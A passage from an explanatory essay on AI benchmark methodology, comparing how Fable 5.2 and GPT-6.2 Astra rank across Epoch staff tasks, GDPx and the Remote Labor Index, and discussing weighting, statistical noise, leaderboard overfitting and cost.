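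All the curves rise with ability, so a model with a higher $\theta$ has a higher expected score on every benchmark. The index therefore assumes that, apart from noise, one model in any pair dominates the other. If one model is better at programming and another at law, both may get the same $\theta$, and their difference appears only in the errors of the fit.

Choosing which benchmarks to include also weights them. When Lin and Lin listed the same benchmark several times, models moved by an average of 1.95 places in the ranking under equal weighting, but only 0.63 places when benchmarks with similar descriptions shared their weight.

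### Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra

In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were about level at the top of Epoch's index. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested them and four other models on tasks from the work of Epoch's staff. The results were graded by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points less than Fable 5.2, and none of the six models met the standard on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

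A newer paper, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), ranks the two in the opposite order. It used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and cybersecurity, in which Kan and colleagues expect the most advanced models to be most valuable. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 19.3% and Fable 5.2 second with 16.4%, although Kan and colleagues describe Astra as bad at software engineering.

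So neither model is ahead on both suites, and which one has the higher average depends on the weights and the scale. If we average the percentages, GPT-6.2 Astra is ahead only when GDPx gets more than 85% of the weight. But GDPx is much harder, so its scores are low and the gaps between models are small. If we compare ratios instead, by averaging the logarithms of the scores, Astra is ahead whenever GDPx gets more than 59% of the weight.

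GDPx has a second leaderboard because safety filters stop some models from attempting certain tasks. The second leaderboard leaves out cybersecurity, biology and alignment (making AI systems behave as intended), and gives partial credit in law and finance. Kan and colleagues think either version could be called correct. The first suits users who need help in all the fields, while the second measures ability more fairly. An OpenAI model leads both.

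The Remote Labor Index consists of freelance projects that professionals were paid to do, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. An AI agent's score is the share of projects on which people judge its work to be at least as good as the professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out, and Fable 5 later scored 15.8%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) gives 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra.

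### What a benchmark win leaves open

A model that wins every task in a suite may still lose on the next one. In the earlier example with 10 independent tasks, a model that won all 10 would still have a 1/2 chance of winning an 11th. With shared general ability, the chance rises to 11/12. (This is the first model's probability of winning all 11 tasks, 1/12, divided by its probability of winning the first 10, 1/11.) This assumes that the new task resembles the tested ones as much as they resemble each other. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives reasons to doubt this for real work. Benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for a particular benchmark.

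A win may also be due to chance. Epoch's October tests used 11 staff tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If the gap between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average gap over 11 tasks has a standard error of about 7.5 points. A gap of 17 points would probably be real, but a gap of 3 could easily be luck. GDPx has many more tasks, but if each were scored pass or fail, each model's score would still have a standard error of almost 3 points, about the same as GPT-6.2 Astra's lead. Benchmark developers seldom check whether gaps could be due to chance. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, cite a review of 445 benchmarks in which only 16% came with any statistical tests.

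The more often developers reuse a test set, the more likely they are to choose models that suit its particular questions. A benchmark with a single ranking that announces only new records reduces this risk, because developers learn little from each attempt. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that this protection weakens when users can choose their own weights, because many more models can then rank first under some set of weights. In the worst case, the number of test questions needed for reliable results grows exponentially with the number of criteria, up to a limit that depends on how many models developers submit.

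Allouah and Duchi also attacked four real suites. They submitted thousands of systems that sent each question to one of two existing models at random, then used the feedback to build a final system. When the feedback included every result that no earlier one dominated, the final system ranked first on the test set but not on fresh questions in 95% of trials. When it included only new overall records, this happened in 49% of trials. These attacks were deliberate, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development has the same effect.

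Most leaderboards also leave out cost. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beats Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost. If the same cost ratio held for Epoch's staff tasks, and the value of work rose in proportion to its grade, Fable 5.2's work would be worth more than GPT-6.2 Astra's by 17% of the value of perfect work, but the extra cost would be 95% of Fable 5.2's price. Fable 5.2 would therefore be the better choice only for tasks where perfect work is worth more than about 5.6 times what the model costs to run.

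Comparisons with people also depend on which people we choose. On Epoch's tasks, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor, but not as well as Epoch expects of an employee. For the Remote Labor Index, the natural benchmark is about 50% rather than 100%, because if evaluators compared two equally good professionals, each would do at least as well as the other on at least half of the projects. An agent could reach 41% by doing very well on some kinds of project and failing completely at others.

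*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) uses a definition of artificial general intelligence that requires an AI to be "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" done on a computer. Mollick thinks Fable 5.2 almost meets this definition, though the model still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. Such gaps matter most when one bad part spoils the whole result. In the investment banking tests, GPT-5.4 met just over half of the grading criteria, but the bankers who reviewed the models' work would not have sent any of it to a client without changes.
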